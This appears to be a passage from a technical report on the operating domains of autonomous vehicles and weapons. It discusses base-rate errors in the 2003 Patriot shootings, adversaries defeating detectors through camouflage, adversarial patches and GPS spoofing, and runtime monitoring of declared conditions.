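Dust removes this advantage. If the truck ahead raises enough dust to cut visibility to 15 m, the truck behind can stop within that distance only at 34 km/h or less. The developer therefore has to limit speed according to both surface and visibility. Because the convoy creates the dust, a test with a single truck would not reveal the problem.

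A route also has to be inside the domain along its whole length. Suppose 120 of the 180 km are paved and meet every motorway limit. The truck still can't complete the trip, and even a 5 m ford would block it. The army could put a driver on board for the last 60 km, pay for the wider domain, or build a bridge and surface the track. The last option changes the operational domain to fit the truck, which is much easier on a permanent route than on one that will move next week.

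### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Checkpoint guards have to tell friendly trucks from hostile ones, and air-defence crews have to do the same with aircraft in much less time. The American Patriot system detects aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down with its own missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down an American and a British aircraft, killing three crew members, Fox News reported. A US pilot also attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

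Defense Science Board (2005), which summarizes an inquiry by a Pentagon advisory panel, reports that Patriot classified one of the two aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and crews had learned to trust the software. The Board considered this design suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Board rounds this to 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

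With so few missiles, even a very accurate classifier would produce mostly false targets. Let *f* be the number of friendly sorties, *m* the number of missiles, *q* the share of friendly sorties that the system misclassifies, and *d* the share of missiles that it detects. Then:

Share of apparent missiles that are friendly aircraft = *fq* / (*fq* + *md*)

The table assumes, for illustration, that the system misclassifies one friendly sortie in 1,000 and detects every missile. The heavy attack is invented.

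| | Iraq, 2003 | Heavy missile attack |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly sorties | 41,000 | 1,000 |
| Enemy missiles | 9 | 1,000 |
| Friendly aircraft classified as missiles | 41 | 1 |
| False share of apparent missiles | 41 of 50, or 82% | 1 of 1,001, or 0.1% |

The classifier is equally accurate in both columns, and each aircraft and missile could look exactly as it did in tests; only the mix of aircraft and missiles has changed. This is a form of distribution shift. A domain that lists the permitted objects without their frequencies would not capture it, because the condition "friendly aircraft present" would be true in both columns.

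Patriot units fired at friendly aircraft twice in 41,000 sorties. That is an error rate of about 0.005%, far lower than one in 1,000, yet those aircraft were two of the 11 targets the units fired at. Counting sorties is a simplification, because some flights never came near a battery and several batteries could observe the same flight. The Board estimated that there were millions of possible observations, so even a tiny chance of error in each could lead to a shooting.

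The mix was one of several causes. The electronic system that should have identified friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot batteries also received little information from other radars, and some had weak links even to their own headquarters. The Board found too little data to establish the exact causes, and its full report is classified. None of the three main shortfalls in the public summary involves enemy jamming or deception.

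The Board recommended giving operators more control. This makes sense when most apparent missiles are false, but each check takes time that a crew may not have during a heavy attack. The Board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would reduce the proportion of apparent missiles that are false. If corridors kept 90% of friendly sorties away from the batteries in the illustrative example, the number of false targets would fall from 41 to about four with the same classifier.

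### Legal status

The supply truck must avoid hitting anyone, so it doesn't need to distinguish soldiers from other people. A weapon's users must make that distinction because the law of armed conflict allows them to attack enemy combatants but not civilians, except those taking a direct part in the fighting. They also may not attack anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

Legal status is part of the situation, but a sensor can't measure it as it measures rain. A man whom a camera records with a rifle beside a road could be a soldier, a farmer guarding his animals, or a fighter about to put the rifle down. His status can also change in a few seconds while his appearance hardly changes.

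More training data can't fully solve the problem of telling combatants from civilians when they look alike. Suppose that, of every 100 people who look a certain way to a camera, 70 are combatants and 30 are civilians. Even the best possible classifier using only those pictures would misclassify 30 people if it called them all combatants, and 70 if it called them all civilians. To do better, it would need other information, such as what each person did over the previous hour or what local people told the soldiers.

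Legal status is easier to recognize in road traffic than in war. An ambulance on an emergency call has a special legal status, which its lights and siren signal. Uniforms, white flags and the red cross also signal status in war, but most civilians wear nothing that marks them as civilians, and people may surrender in ways that are missing from a system's training data.

Stumborg and colleagues phrase the condition as a question for planners about whether people or objects that the law protects from attack will be present. A commander can sometimes answer this before a mission and set its limits to match, for instance by allowing only a type of target that civilians don't own. Such limits are substitutes for legal status and can fail. An air-defence radar is military equipment wherever it is, but the people around it may be civilians. The commander must also judge whether the expected harm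 to them would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that judgment can't be made from sensor readings.

### Where military conditions are simpler

Military conditions aren't always harder than civilian ones. A city street can contain cyclists, children, roadworks, delivery vans and drivers who ignore the rules. The open sea has fewer obstacles and slower vessels, according to roboticlab.eu's *Operational Domains, ODD, and System Context*, although waves, corrosion and limited connectivity cause other problems.

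In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), a former Pentagon official, finds it easier to imagine accurate autonomous weapons against ships or aircraft than against individual people, because someone would have to judge whether those people are combatants. He considers an autonomous tank one of the hardest systems to create and test because it could meet so many kinds of targets and circumstances. In general, he argues, the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to use autonomy without weakening human accountability.

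Horowitz's main example is Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to automatic when there are more incoming threats than a person can track and engage. Horowitz considers its decades-long record safe, including its recent use against missiles in the Red Sea. The switch also restricts the mix of objects the gun faces in automatic mode, because the operator turns it on when many threats are approaching. That is when a given error rate produces the smallest share of false targets.

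Patriot supports this argument too. Recognising missiles was the part of its task that went well. Its batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and one probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

The argument is sound as long as "simple" describes the whole situation, including friendly forces and bystanders. The sky over Iraq was crowded with friendly aircraft, even though it had no cyclists or roadworks. A gun that can safely fire automatically far out at sea may be unsafe near a port, where there are ferries, fishing boats and friendly helicopters. The gun's domain should include limits on this traffic as well as on the kinds of missile it can hit.

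## Conditions chosen by an opponent

An opponent picks the conditions in which a system fails, within the limits of their access and resources, whereas natural conditions occur at frequencies unrelated to the system's weaknesses. For example, the local climate determines how often it rains on the hospital shuttle's route, regardless of how well the shuttle brakes in the wet, but someone who wanted the shuttle to crash and had seen it skid would wait for a wet day.

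### Average rate and worst case

The expected failure rate weights each condition by its share of use. With invented figures for a system that works in three conditions, it comes out like this:

| Condition | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Uncommon | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Rare | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **0.38%** |

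If an opponent can always produce the rare condition, the failure rate no longer depends on the shares. It becomes the largest fᵢ among the conditions the opponent can produce, which is 20% here. This is more than 50 times the expected rate, even though the system itself is unchanged.

Many opponents can produce the rare condition only some of the time. If they manage it on a share *a* of occasions and nature supplies the rest, the rate is:

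R = (1 − a) × 0.38% + a × 20%

At a = 10% this gives about 2.3%, and at a = 25% about 5.3%. Even occasional interference soon outweighs everything nature contributes.

An opponent who can't create a condition, such as fog, can wait for it. A condition that occurs 1% of the time is present for about 88 hours a year, which is enough for an intruder who needs only one hour.

Earlier test results no longer bound the risk once an opponent can choose the conditions. Suppose a tester draws 300 trials from ordinary use, where the expected failure rate is 0.38%. The chance that none fails is about one in three (0.9962³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.32). If none fails, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 1%, which is correct for ordinary use. But only about three of the 300 trials took place in the rare condition, and the opponent can make that condition the usual one.

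The tester could instead run 300 trials in each condition. The rare condition would then produce about 60 failures, making the problem obvious. This is the right approach for a system with opponents, but it works only for conditions that someone has listed.

The two measures can also rank systems differently. Suppose the developer retrains the model and the three failure rates become 0.05%, 0.5% and 22%. The expected rate falls from 0.38% to 0.31%, so the new version is better for a user without opponents, but it is slightly worse against an opponent who can always produce the rare condition.

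### What limits the opponent

A worst case of 20% assumes that the opponent can produce the rare condition, can pay for it and knows that it works, but any of these assumptions may be wrong.

In an illustrative calculation, each failure is worth 100 units to the opponent, who subtracts the cost of producing the condition from the expected gain.

| Condition | Failure rate | Expected gain | Cost | Net gain |
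|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Uncommon | 1% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare | 20% | 20 | 25 | −5 |

A rational opponent picks the uncommon condition, and the system fails 1% of the time. If the cost of the rare condition falls from 25 to 10, its net gain becomes 10, so the opponent switches to it and the failure rate rises to 20%. The risk therefore depends on costs that the developer doesn't control and may not monitor. A defender can also reduce the risk without improving the system, by making the worst condition more expensive to produce.

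Opponents are also often unsure what works. Suppose they have ten possible disguises. One makes a detector fail 20% of the time, and the other nine make it fail 1% of the time. If they pick disguises at random, the detector fails 2.9% of the time on average. To find the most effective one, they might try each disguise 20 times and look for the one that succeeds about four times. That takes 200 attempts, which is a lot if each failed attempt loses a boat, but very little if they can test the disguises on their own copy of the detector.

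Opponents learn more about a system from every engagement, so their uncertainty protects it less the longer it is in service. If they capture one, they can learn most of what they don't already know.

### Disguise and camouflage

In the best-known case of people outwitting a detector, US Marines did it with almost no resources. Paul Scharre describes the case in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, as recounted in Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. DARPA was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad in complex urban surroundings. A squad of Marines walked around in front of it for six days to supply training data. On the seventh day, they had to reach the robot and touch it without being detected.

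Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre that the system detected none of the eight Marines. Two of them somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he approached.

If the eight attempts had been independent, the result would imply with 95% confidence that the detection rate against such tricks was below about 31%. But two Marines shared a box, so the attempts were not fully independent. The account is also one official's recollection, and Scharre says the test does not indicate what AI could do in 2023, let alone now.

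The trial is still a useful example of an opponent selecting conditions. People almost never approach a robot by somersault in ordinary life, so a test set that perfectly represented ordinary use would contain no such cases. The Marines did it on the first day they had a reason to, and having no technical knowledge of the software hardly limited them.

Military camouflage has a longer history, but its designers meant it to fool human eyes. Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025), in *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, tested whether it works the same way on a detector. They timed how long volunteers took to find a single person in a camouflage suit in each picture. They also measured how far to one side a volunteer could look and still identify the person. They compared both measurements with the confidence of YOLOv4-tiny, a small general-purpose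 object detector, on the same scenes.

Overall, the detector's results closely matched the volunteers' on which people were hard to see. The results diverged at short range, where high-contrast patches that break up the body's outline had a particularly strong effect on the detector. An army therefore can't rely on trials with human observers to predict how well its detectors will work against an enemy's camouflage close up. The study used still pictures, which favour camouflage because a moving person is much easier to spot.

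### Patterns designed to fool a detector

Some researchers design printed patterns to make a detector fail. The results so far are mixed and depend heavily on whether the test took place on a computer or outdoors.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested whether printed patterns could hide vehicles from a detector viewing them from above. In simulation, the most effective arrangement cut the detector's score for the presence of a vehicle by about 86% on average. In physical tests, a different arrangement worked best, cutting the score by roughly 66% to 80%. Simulating bad weather while designing the patterns did not reliably make them more effective.

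The effects are large, but the researchers knew everything about the detector they were attacking, YOLOv3, which is old. For testers, the change in ranking matters more than the percentages, because a team that tried only the attack that looked worst in simulation would have missed the one that was worst in reality.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports a large test of published attacks against commercial sign-recognition systems. Existing attacks succeeded every time against certain functions of certain systems, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier academic work had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems remember where they have seen a sign, so an attack that works for only part of the vehicle's approach may have no effect. The lower overall rate is only partly reassuring, because an opponent would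 target a function that existing attacks defeat every time.

A pattern can also reveal what it is supposed to hide if a defender looks for the pattern itself. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022), researchers trained another detector to find such patterns, and most were easier to detect than vehicles. The detector did about as well on patterns that were not in its training set, which suggests that a defender doesn't need a sample of every new one.

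### A boat that looks harmless

A study of small uncrewed boats shows how these trade-offs combine. Ukraine has used such boats against warships and ports, and the Houthi movement in Yemen has used them against merchant ships in the Red Sea, sometimes using fishing boats as camouflage or putting dummies on board. At 40 knots, a boat covers five nautical miles in under eight minutes, so a port's defenders have to recognise it early among a lot of ordinary traffic.

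Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tested printed hull patterns against a shore camera's detector. The patterns hid the boat in up to 29% of attempts, and less often when the attacker knew less about the detector. None of the 420 configurations made the detector label a hostile boat as a harmless one.

By the rule of three, 420 trials without a relabelling would put the relabelling rate below about 0.7%. That limit would apply only to an attacker who drew patterns from the same pool as Reifschneider. A real attacker can search outside that pool, so the result is evidence that relabelling is difficult, but it does not prove an upper limit on how often such an attacker would succeed.

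A boat hidden from the camera still appears on radar, and a radar track without a matching camera detection is a reason for an alarm. An attacker does better by converting a real fishing boat, which the detector will correctly classify as a fishing boat. This requires no pattern and no knowledge of the detector.

Reifschneider's proposed defence compares what the boat looks like with how it moves. A check on how fast the boat is closing on the port flagged 94% to 95% of simulated attacks in which a boat labelled as a pleasure craft headed straight for the port at 15 to 20 knots. A check on speed alone flagged 12% of them. Attackers can avoid both checks by going slowly, but they then need about 31 minutes to cover six nautical miles, compared with nine minutes at 40 knots.

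The defence has weaknesses too. An attacker who pretends to pass by and turns towards the port late can cut the warning time to about a minute. The two checks together also flag 12.3% of harmless pleasure craft, so a harbour with 200 such approaches a day (an invented figure) would have about 25 false alarms daily. Nearly every alarm would then be false, as with the Patriot batteries in Iraq.

The evaluation ran entirely on a computer, with simulated attacks added to recorded ship positions, which were used in place of radar tracks. The percentages are therefore better for comparing the two checks than for predicting results at a real port.

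### What jamming and spoofing take away

An opponent can also jam or spoof the radio signals on which a system depends.

| What the system relies on | After jamming | After spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | No position and no precise time | A wrong position or time that looks valid |
| Radio link to an operator | No commands to the system, no video or data back | Possibly false commands or data, if the link lacks protection |
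| How soon anyone notices | Usually at once | Perhaps not until something else disagrees |

Spoofing is more dangerous than jamming for a system with a declared domain. Many domains include a permitted area, and the system checks whether its position is inside. If someone shifts the delivery robot's apparent position by 300 metres, the robot can drive out of the town centre while every position check still passes. If the signal is jammed, the robot has no position to check and can treat that as a reason to stop.

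Aircraft use satellite signals for much more than navigation. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), published by the airlines' trade association, lists what can go wrong when there is interference with these signals. The system that warns of high ground may tell pilots to pull up when there is no danger, or fail to warn them of real danger. Aircraft may broadcast a false position to others nearby or lose their collision-avoidance system. The text link to air traffic controllers can also fail, because it uses satellite time.

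The effects can also outlast the interference. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases. An airliner at 800 km/h covers 400 km in that time. A domain that only required clear signals at the aircraft's current location would not account for this, because the receiver may still not be working there.

### How common interference has become

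IATA collects data recorded on board aircraft from more than 300 operators, which makes its figures more consistent than reports from pilots.

| Year | GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

The rate of signal loss doubled in four years, and most of the rise had happened by 2024. The 2025 figure may still rise as late reports come in. The data starts in August 2021 and includes signal losses from any cause, so it doesn't measure hostile action alone. However, IATA names military forces as the most significant source of deliberate interference with civil aviation. Losses cluster near conflict zones, so flights near them face a much higher risk than flights across quiet regions, a difference the average doesn't show.

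Figures on the jamming of ships come mainly from companies that sell the data. Windward, a maritime intelligence firm, counted an average of 972 ships a day affected by jamming around the Strait of Hormuz between 15 and 18 June 2025. The count was 693 on one day and 1,155 on another.

In the first 24 hours after the American and Israeli strikes on Iran of 28 February 2026, GPS interference disrupted more than 1,100 commercial ships in the region, according to Windward figures in a CNN report, Hunt (2026), *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*. The ships' navigation systems wrongly placed them at airports, on Iranian land and at a nuclear power plant. A week later, Windward put the number of ships at more than 1,650.

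Hunt also reports that Lloyd's List Intelligence, another data company, logged 1,735 events on 655 vessels between the start of the war and 3 March. That is far fewer vessels over a longer period than in Windward's count, so the two companies must be counting different things. But both recorded a steep rise. In the Lloyd's data, daily events rose from 350 to 672 within days.

In the third quarter of 2026, interference incidents averaged 5,131 a day worldwide and affected 124,235 different vessels, according to Windward figures reported in PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*. The number of incidents rose by less than 1% from the previous quarter. As in aviation, interference seems to have settled at a high level.

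The academic study *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) searched position broadcasts from over 367,000 vessels, sent between November 2024 and February 2025, for places where many ships appeared to make physically impossible movements at once. It found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. One was in the Red Sea, where spoofing had begun months before it led the container ship *MSC Antonia* to run aground.

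Hardly any of this was aimed at the bulk carriers, tankers and container ships it affected. Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation told Lloyd's List that he thought Iran was trying to deny use of the strait, while neighbouring countries had switched on their defences against drones.

A merchant shipowner needs to know how the ship performs when its positions are false or missing, however likely either is at the moment. Last year's average doesn't reliably predict how often this will happen, because the frequency depends on decisions made in a war and can double in three days. Assuming the worst case would be too pessimistic, because nobody is searching for that particular ship's weaknesses.

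Interference can also occur far from a war. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes an incident on 29 January 2026 involving seven ships approaching the Port of Long Beach.

Regulators have started to treat lost signals as something crews should expect. EASA (2026) revised its safety bulletin on the subject in July and added standard phrases for pilots and controllers to use during interference. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency told mariners in October to practise fixing their position by radar, landmarks and the stars, according to PortNews.

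### Drones that lose their link

In Ukraine, jamming is aimed at the drones. A pilot steering a drone by radio needs to receive video and send commands, and a jammer near the drone's target can cut off both during the last few hundred metres of flight. Faragher calls jamming and spoofing an "easy, straightforward shield" against drone attacks.

One answer to a lost link is terminal guidance, onboard software that keeps a drone on course for a chosen target. Just Security gives several examples. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could already pursue a selected target after losing the data connection. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, each drone could adjust its flight path after losing its pilot's signal. Ukrainian intelligence says the Russian V2U, in use since February 2025, can work without a radio link and reportedly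 select its own targets.

These accounts show that the technology exists, but they contain no hit rates. The manufacturers and the two armies are best placed to supply them, but all have reasons to exaggerate or conceal. Even the basic facts can be contested. Some analysts concluded that Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacked people in Libya without a connection to an operator, but the manufacturer disputes that description.

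Simple arithmetic shows why large claims could be true and still mislead. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pilot keeps the link to the end on 30% of flights and hits the target on 60% of those. Every other flight misses, so the hit rate is 18%. Terminal guidance that hits half the time after the link fails would raise it to 53%:

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 50% = 53%

On a front with little jamming, where the link survives on 90% of flights, the same guidance would raise the hit rate from 54% to 59%. A claim that terminal guidance triples the hit rate is therefore hard to use without the share of flights that lost their link, and an opponent controls much of that share.

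A drone that relies on its camera for terminal guidance, the final approach to the target, is less vulnerable to jamming but more vulnerable to decoys and camouflage. When developers remove one condition in which the drone fails, the enemy will look for the condition in which it now performs worst.

### Opponents in civilian life

Civilian systems also have opponents, although they usually have less money and milder aims than military ones. Because a delivery robot reliably stops for pedestrians, a thief could easily halt it by stepping in front of it, and then open its lid. A teenager might cover its camera with a sticker for fun. Neither needs to know anything about neural networks.

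Some interference comes from people who are not targeting the system they disrupt. IATA's list of possible jamming sources includes "personal privacy devices", small jammers that a driver might carry to avoid being tracked. The driver's motive does not change the effect on an aircraft overhead.

Road signs are an obvious target because anyone can reach them. Reifschneider mentions one earlier study in which stickers on a stop sign made a classifier label it a speed limit sign, and another in which patches on the road surface made a production car steer out of its lane.

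Road-vehicle rules generally deal with such people outside the domain description, chiefly in ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering. Developers who follow it identify what an attacker might want to compromise and assess how much harm that would do and how feasible each attack is. The feasibility rating is close to the cost calculation above because it depends on what an attacker would have to spend or know, whereas a domain description lists the conditions the vehicle can handle.

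The division works well when someone breaks into a car's software, but it is less clear when someone puts a sticker on a stop sign, because that attacker never touches the car or sends it a signal. The team responsible for the domain may regard the sticker as an attack and leave it to the security team, which looks for ways into the vehicle's electronics and may regard it as just a damaged sign. A converted fishing boat raises the same problem because its owner has not hacked anything.

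### Attribute of the domain or separate security case

Military and civilian practice address hostile action in different places. US military policy lists expected countermeasures alongside environments and targets, much like an attribute of an operational design domain. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported in 2012 that the first version of Directive 3000.09 already included countermeasures among the causes of failure. For road vehicles, hostile action is covered in a separate security case, which is a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system is adequately protected against potential attackers.

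The case for treating jamming as an attribute is that an attribute has a range, which a tester can check. "Works for up to 40 minutes without satellite signals" is a clear requirement, whereas "is adequately protected against jamming" leaves the tester to decide what counts as adequate. This approach also puts all the limits in one document, so a commander or fleet manager who checks the weather limits will see the jamming limits too.

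The effect on the system is often the same whatever the cause. IATA's risk assessment lists solar storms and reflections from buildings alongside jamming and spoofing because all four can take away or corrupt the same signal. The team that built the drone detector for a sensitive site took the same approach with its green-painted drone.

The argument against excluding conditions an opponent chooses is that an exclusion is only useful if somebody can act on it. The shuttle can detect heavy rain and park. Excluding decoys doesn't help the drone, because a decoy it recognises is harmless and a decoy it fails to recognise won't trigger an exit. Like the farm cultivator's rule against tall people, the exclusion shifts the blame for a failure without changing its probability.

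Publishing a limit can also help an opponent, who, unlike the weather, can use it to choose conditions the system can't handle. If a document gives 40 minutes as the longest loss of signal that a vehicle can handle, an opponent who reads it knows to jam the signal for longer. Developers can keep the number secret, but then a city council can't compare it with conditions on its own streets.

A security case avoids both problems because it starts with the opponent. It covers who would attack, what they would gain and what resources they could commit, which together determine whether the worst case is realistic. But its conclusions may never reach the person who decides whether to operate today. A dispatcher cannot tell from a finding that jamming is "feasible for a state" whether a truck can leave at 14:00.

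Separating the effect from the opponent resolves much of the dispute. The domain should list effects that the system can measure or that testers can reproduce, such as lost signals, a covered camera or a position error of a given size. The security case should describe the people who might cause those effects, including their aims and budgets. Developers can then use it to set the ranges in the domain. If intelligence suggests that an enemy can jam a valley for an hour, and the domain covers only 40 minutes of jamming, the developer has to extend that range or the army has to avoid the valley.

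Deception fits this scheme less well than denial does. Testers should include false positions and disguised boats in the test plan, and the domain can record what they tried, but the running system may still be unable to detect such deception.

### After the opponent adapts

The main test of either method comes after the system enters service. In the radar-hunting drone example, the enemy sets out a third kind of decoy three months after reviewers approved the drone for use against jamming and two other kinds.

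Even if the developers treated decoys as an attribute, their list does not include the third kind of decoy. The drone mistakes it for a radar vehicle and attacks it, whether the definition is permissive or restrictive. The attribute helps afterwards, because the developers then know exactly what to add and which tests to repeat.

A security case written before fielding would do no better than a list of attributes on the first day. It might have predicted that the enemy would try new decoys, but that prediction wouldn't help the drone recognise them. The advantage of a good security case is that it describes an opponent who can learn, so it needs regular review, whereas a list of attributes looks finished once every entry has a range. A security case still becomes just as outdated if no one reviews it after approval.

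What matters more than the choice of document is how quickly its owners respond. Let T be the number of days between one new decoy and the next, and let *n*, *r* and *t* be the days needed to notice it, retrain the model and test the result. As long as these add up to less than T, the share of time during which the drone is vulnerable is:

(n + r + t) / T

In a made-up example, an opponent introduces a new decoy every 60 days, and it takes 10 days to notice the decoy, 2 to retrain the drone's system and 30 to test it. The drone is then vulnerable for 42 days in every 60, or 70% of the time. Cutting the tests to 5 days reduces this to 28%. But at 20 trials a day, it also reduces the number of trials from 600 to 100. If no trial fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate rises from about 0.5% to about 3%.

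West and colleagues describe cases in which forces responded quickly. In mid-2022, Russian troops used new camouflage and decoys that confused the recognition software on small Ukrainian drones. Soldiers and volunteer technicians retrained the model on new pictures and installed the updated model on the drones within days. In a NATO exercise, jamming cut the control links of a group of robot vehicles, and technicians fitted the vehicles overnight with radios on other frequencies and an optical link.

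The article has no data on how well the Ukrainian drones performed before or after the fix, so the cases show that a fast response is possible but not how effective it was. West and colleagues also worry about quality control. When each unit arranges its own fixes, two drones of the same type may no longer behave the same way, and nobody can say which version the tests covered.

They also argue that the Marines who beat DARPA's detector would have had less success on later days if its developers had retrained it on the new data. That is plausible for somersaults and cardboard boxes. But the Marines came up with those in one day, and nothing suggests that they had run out of ideas. Retraining counters a trick the opponent has already used, and the opponent may be able to invent a new one just as easily.

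Defences should last longer when attackers need more effort to get around them. Reifschneider's checks set limits on speed and closing rate for each class of boat that the camera reports. A new disguise may change the class and therefore the limits, but the attacker still has to keep the boat's motion within them or practise a late turn among other traffic. Staying within the limits slows the attack, which gives the defenders more time. The port can also place a patrol boat where late turns would have to start. The attacker can adapt to that as well, but would have to do more than repaint the boat.

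## Checking the declared conditions during operation

A runtime monitor is a component that checks whether stated conditions still hold while a system is running. Most of the difficulty is in getting reliable values, since comparing a value with its limit is easy. Shakeri leaves measurement error to later work.

For each attribute, a monitor goes through five steps:

1. It senses the attribute or infers it from other readings.
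2. It estimates how wrong the value could be.
3. It compares the value, allowing for the error, with the limit.
4. It predicts the value for the next minute or so.
5. It selects a response, such as carrying on, slowing down or starting a fallback.

The comparison can have three results: inside the domain, outside it, or uncertain. Suppose the hospital shuttle, which needs visibility of at least 150 m, has a sensor that errs by up to 30 m. At a reading of 200 m the shuttle is certainly inside its domain, and at 100 m it is certainly outside. At 160 m the result is uncertain, because the true visibility could be anything from 130 to 190 m. The safe choice is to treat "uncertain" as "outside", but then a poor sensor makes the shuttle stop more often when it is actually inside its domain. If the sensor erred by up to 100 m, the shuttle would have to stop at any reading below 250 m.

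### Measured, inferred and reported attributes

| How the monitor gets the value | Examples | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | Speed, position | Noise, wear, a blocked sensor |
| Inference from other readings | Road friction, visibility | Wrong assumptions about what the readings mean |
| Reports from outside | Weather warnings, roadworks notices | Old, missing or mistaken reports |

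Friction is hard to monitor because a vehicle can measure it directly only by making its tyres slip. Until they slip, the monitor has to infer friction from the air temperature, the rain and the look of the road. Averaging repeated measurements reduces random noise but doesn't correct a wrong inference. If black ice looks like wet asphalt in the camera images, the monitor will overestimate friction however many images it uses.

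Outside reports can cover conditions far beyond sensor range, such as a closed lane 10 km ahead, but they go out of date. If visibility can fall by 0.1 m a second, a ten-minute-old report may overstate it by 60 m, plus any error the report had when it was issued. The absence of a roadworks notice also doesn't prove that there are no roadworks.

Some attributes have no data source. Shakeri gives the example of a vehicle without a smoke detector. If its developer writes "no smoke" into the domain, nothing on board can check that condition, so the developer has to add a sensor or rely on a person to check before departure.

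A monitor can read every attribute perfectly and still miss a problem for a trained model, because the model's limits do not always match those of the whole system, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out. For example, visibility might be 10 km while low sun ruins the camera's images. Statistical detection of unfamiliar inputs checks the images themselves for such problems. The paper adds that developers mostly use trained models because nobody can fully specify the operating conditions, so a monitor for declared attributes often works from an incomplete list.

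### When the monitor has to act

A monitor that waits until a value reaches its limit acts too late, because the response takes time. For an attribute with a minimum, such as visibility, the trigger point is:

Trigger point = limit + (rate of change × response time) + sensor error

Suppose visibility is falling by 5 m each second towards a limit of 200 m. The system needs 30 s to respond, and its sensor errs by up to 30 m:

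200 + (5 × 30) + 30 = 380 m

At a reading of 380 m, the true visibility could be as low as 350 m. If it then falls by 150 m during the 30 s response, it reaches the 200 m minimum just as the response is complete. For an attribute with a maximum, such as wind speed, the developer subtracts the margins for measurement error and for change during the response from the limit instead of adding them.

Developers can also use the formula to decide what to improve. Halving the response time to 15 s would lower the trigger point to 305 m, whereas halving the sensor error would lower it only to 365 m.

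Estimates of the rate of change are often poor. If the monitor calculates the rate from two visibility readings taken 10 s apart, each wrong by up to 30 m, the result can be wrong by up to 6 m a second, which is more than the true rate. Taking the readings a minute apart reduces the error to 1 m a second, but visibility falls by 300 m in that time. An error that is the same in both readings cancels out. A developer can avoid the estimate by always assuming the fastest fall on record for the area, but the system will then make many unnecessary stops.

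The formula works for gradual changes, but a fog bank can have a sharp edge. A car travelling at 90 km/h covers 750 m in 30 s, so if its sensors detect the fog only 400 m ahead, it needs an earlier warning from outside or a lower speed. A fixed boundary is easier to handle because the map shows where it is. With a position error of 10 m, the same car must begin its response 760 m before the end of its permitted zone.

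Each attribute also adds false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks 20 attributes, and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in any hour. If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in an eight-hour day is about 15%.

### Separate thresholds for leaving and returning

A single threshold can make the system switch on and off repeatedly when the value hovers around it. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at 380 m, and the monitor reads 390, 375, 384, 378, 395, 445 and then 452 m. Automated driving goes off at 375, on at 384, off at 378 and on again at 395. Each change could mean another braking manoeuvre or handover to a person.

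The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means setting a higher threshold for returning than for leaving. If automated driving ends below 380 m and resumes only above 450 m, the same readings cause one exit, at 375 m, and one return, at 452 m.

The gap should be wider than the range of readings that sensor error alone can produce. If the error is up to 30 m either way, steady visibility can produce readings up to 60 m apart, so a gap of 70 m is enough. A developer can also require good readings for, say, two minutes before the vehicle resumes. Both measures keep the vehicle parked longer than necessary when the weather really has improved.

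### Restricting the domain after a sensor fault

A sensor fault changes what a vehicle can handle even if the road and weather stay the same. SAE International treats such a fault as separate from the domain, while China's standard includes it among the declared conditions. In 2018, Colwell, Phan and colleagues proposed a safety concept based on another approach, which is to shrink the domain at runtime when a fault occurs. Shakeri, citing their work, explains that developers identify subsets of the domain that apply when the vehicle is running in a degraded mode.

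Suppose the hospital shuttle detects pedestrians with a camera and a radar. Its developer might prepare this table in advance, with invented limits:

| Working sensors | Top speed | Rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and radar | 25 km/h | Below 2.5 mm/h |
| Camera only | 15 km/h | None |
| Radar only | 10 km/h | Below 2.5 mm/h |
| Neither | No driving | No driving |

If the radar fails on a dry day, the shuttle slows to 15 km/h and continues. If it fails in drizzle, the shuttle is immediately outside its restricted domain and needs a fallback, although the weather hasn't changed.

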